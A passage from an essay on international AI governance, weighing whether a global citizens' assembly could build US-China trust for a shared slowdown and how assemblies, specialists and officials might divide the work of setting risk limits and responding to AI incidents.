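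The evidence on governments is less encouraging. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). On a visit to China, he said that the United States opposed "anything to control" the technology, according to Kornbluh. The belief that the winner takes everything corresponds to the last row of the table. But politicians exaggerate when they bargain, so Trump might accept a deal that kept the American lead. Even so, Landemore and Tang's claim that both governments would prefer a shared slowdown if they trusted each other is still an assumption.

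The public seems to see the payoffs differently. In the five national polls that Hendrix collected, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions varied, and the results don't show whether those people would accept slowing down if China did not. But they do suggest that part of the problem lies within the United States, where the people who would share the danger are not always the people who want the lead in AI.

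### Could an assembly supply the trust?

Landemore and Tang say the hunters need a way to check that everyone is at their post and a witness they all believe. The outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could do some of the checking. But the companies bring in these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, which is unlikely to satisfy a rival company, let alone the Chinese government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, as the witness.

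An assembly's members could not tell whether a hidden data centre was training a powerful model. Finding out takes inspectors with access to buildings, chips and records, and countries have to agree to let them in. The assembly could choose the thresholds, question the inspectors in public and say whether their answers were convincing. It might be more believable than either side's experts because it has no commercial or military interests to protect.

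That could matter when two countries already trust each other quite a lot. In the basic stag hunt, raising trust from 70 to 80 per cent would persuade a country to pace, but raising it from 20 to 60 per cent would change nothing. Good inspection would help in more situations, because it reduces both the chance of cheating and the loss from trusting a cheat. An assembly would therefore work better as an addition to inspection than as a substitute for it. It could not help at all if one government preferred being ahead to being safe.

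An assembly might still change what a government prefers. If American and Chinese members heard the same evidence and agreed on a limit, their leaders would find it harder to claim that only the other side wanted to slow down. No experiment has tested this, and the Global Assembly's lack of influence in Glasgow suggests the effect would be small unless the assembly had a formal role in negotiations.

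### A world public and a free choice

A national panel reports to people who share a parliament, newspapers and elections, so politicians who ignore it may face criticism or lose votes. The world has no equivalent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* complains that panels disband while parties and unions last. That applies even more to a global assembly, because almost nobody who heard its result would belong to an organisation that could demand action on it.

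Matching the assembly to the world's population would also cause trouble, because an assembly of 100 would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans. American voters might reasonably ask why they should follow it, and the other 96 members could reply that they would share the danger. Both points are fair, so such an assembly is easier to defend as an adviser than as a ruler. It could give people a hearing before a world public exists, and shared dangers may gradually create such a public.

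Interference by authoritarian governments is a more serious problem. A government could keep its critics out of the lottery, watch the online sessions or punish people for what they said. Suppose that 83 of 100 members decide freely, with 50 supporting a limit on AI and 33 opposing it. If the other 17 all come from one country and vote against the limit on their government's orders, a 60 per cent majority becomes a tie. Secret ballots would help, as would including people from that country who live abroad, though they may differ from those who stayed. The organisers could also publish the result with and without each country's members, to show whether any one country had decided it.

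Leaving out such countries would be worse with AI, because China builds many of the strongest models and its government must believe the witness. Landemore's first tier has the same problem, since ChatGPT and Gemini are not officially available in China. Chinese companies could run their own part of the consultation, but outsiders would have little reason to assume people had answered freely.

### Setting limits before an emergency

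Some of the information an assembly would need is too dangerous to share with its members. A detailed account of how an AI model breaks into hospital computers, for example, could help someone do the same. Members could instead use a summary to decide how much of that danger to accept, but they would then depend on whoever wrote it.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, deals with both secrecy and speed by dividing up the work. The post, from August 2026, distinguishes four tasks. Applied to the AI model, they might look like this:

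| Task | Who does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set values and acceptable risk | An assembly, in advance | Decide how much extra danger to hospitals is worth accepting for cheaper software |
| Diagnose an incident | Specialists | Find out whether the model caused a sudden wave of break-ins |
| Respond to an emergency | Officials, within limits that an assembly helped to set | Suspend access to the model for up to 30 days |
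| Review what happened | An assembly, afterwards | Judge whether the suspension was justified and ended on time |

An assembly can spend months on the first and last tasks without delaying the response to an emergency. Diagnosis requires speed and technical skill, so Xiyue would leave it to specialists, who could also keep dangerous details among themselves. Officials would know beforehand what they were allowed to do, and the public would have helped decide it.

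This is the most practical of the proposals for combining public judgement with speed. It resembles the way Britain's parliament and the HFEA share decisions on embryo research. It also asks citizens the questions that evidence cannot answer.

The boundaries would not always hold, because specialists, like the pathologists who read the rats' livers, must decide how much evidence is enough before they blame the model. An assembly could reduce this problem by stating in advance whether it would rather risk a false alarm or a missed attack. Limits written for today's models might not fit next year's, so new assemblies would have to revise them regularly. Reviewers would need to see enough secret evidence to judge the officials. Perhaps a few members with security clearance could see it, but they would then know more than the rest.

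The idea is harder to apply to the whole world because it assumes that somebody has emergency powers. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, but no UN official can order a company to stop training one. An assembly could already write sensible limits for such an official, but they would have no effect until governments, including those of the United States and China, created the post and agreed to obey whoever held it.
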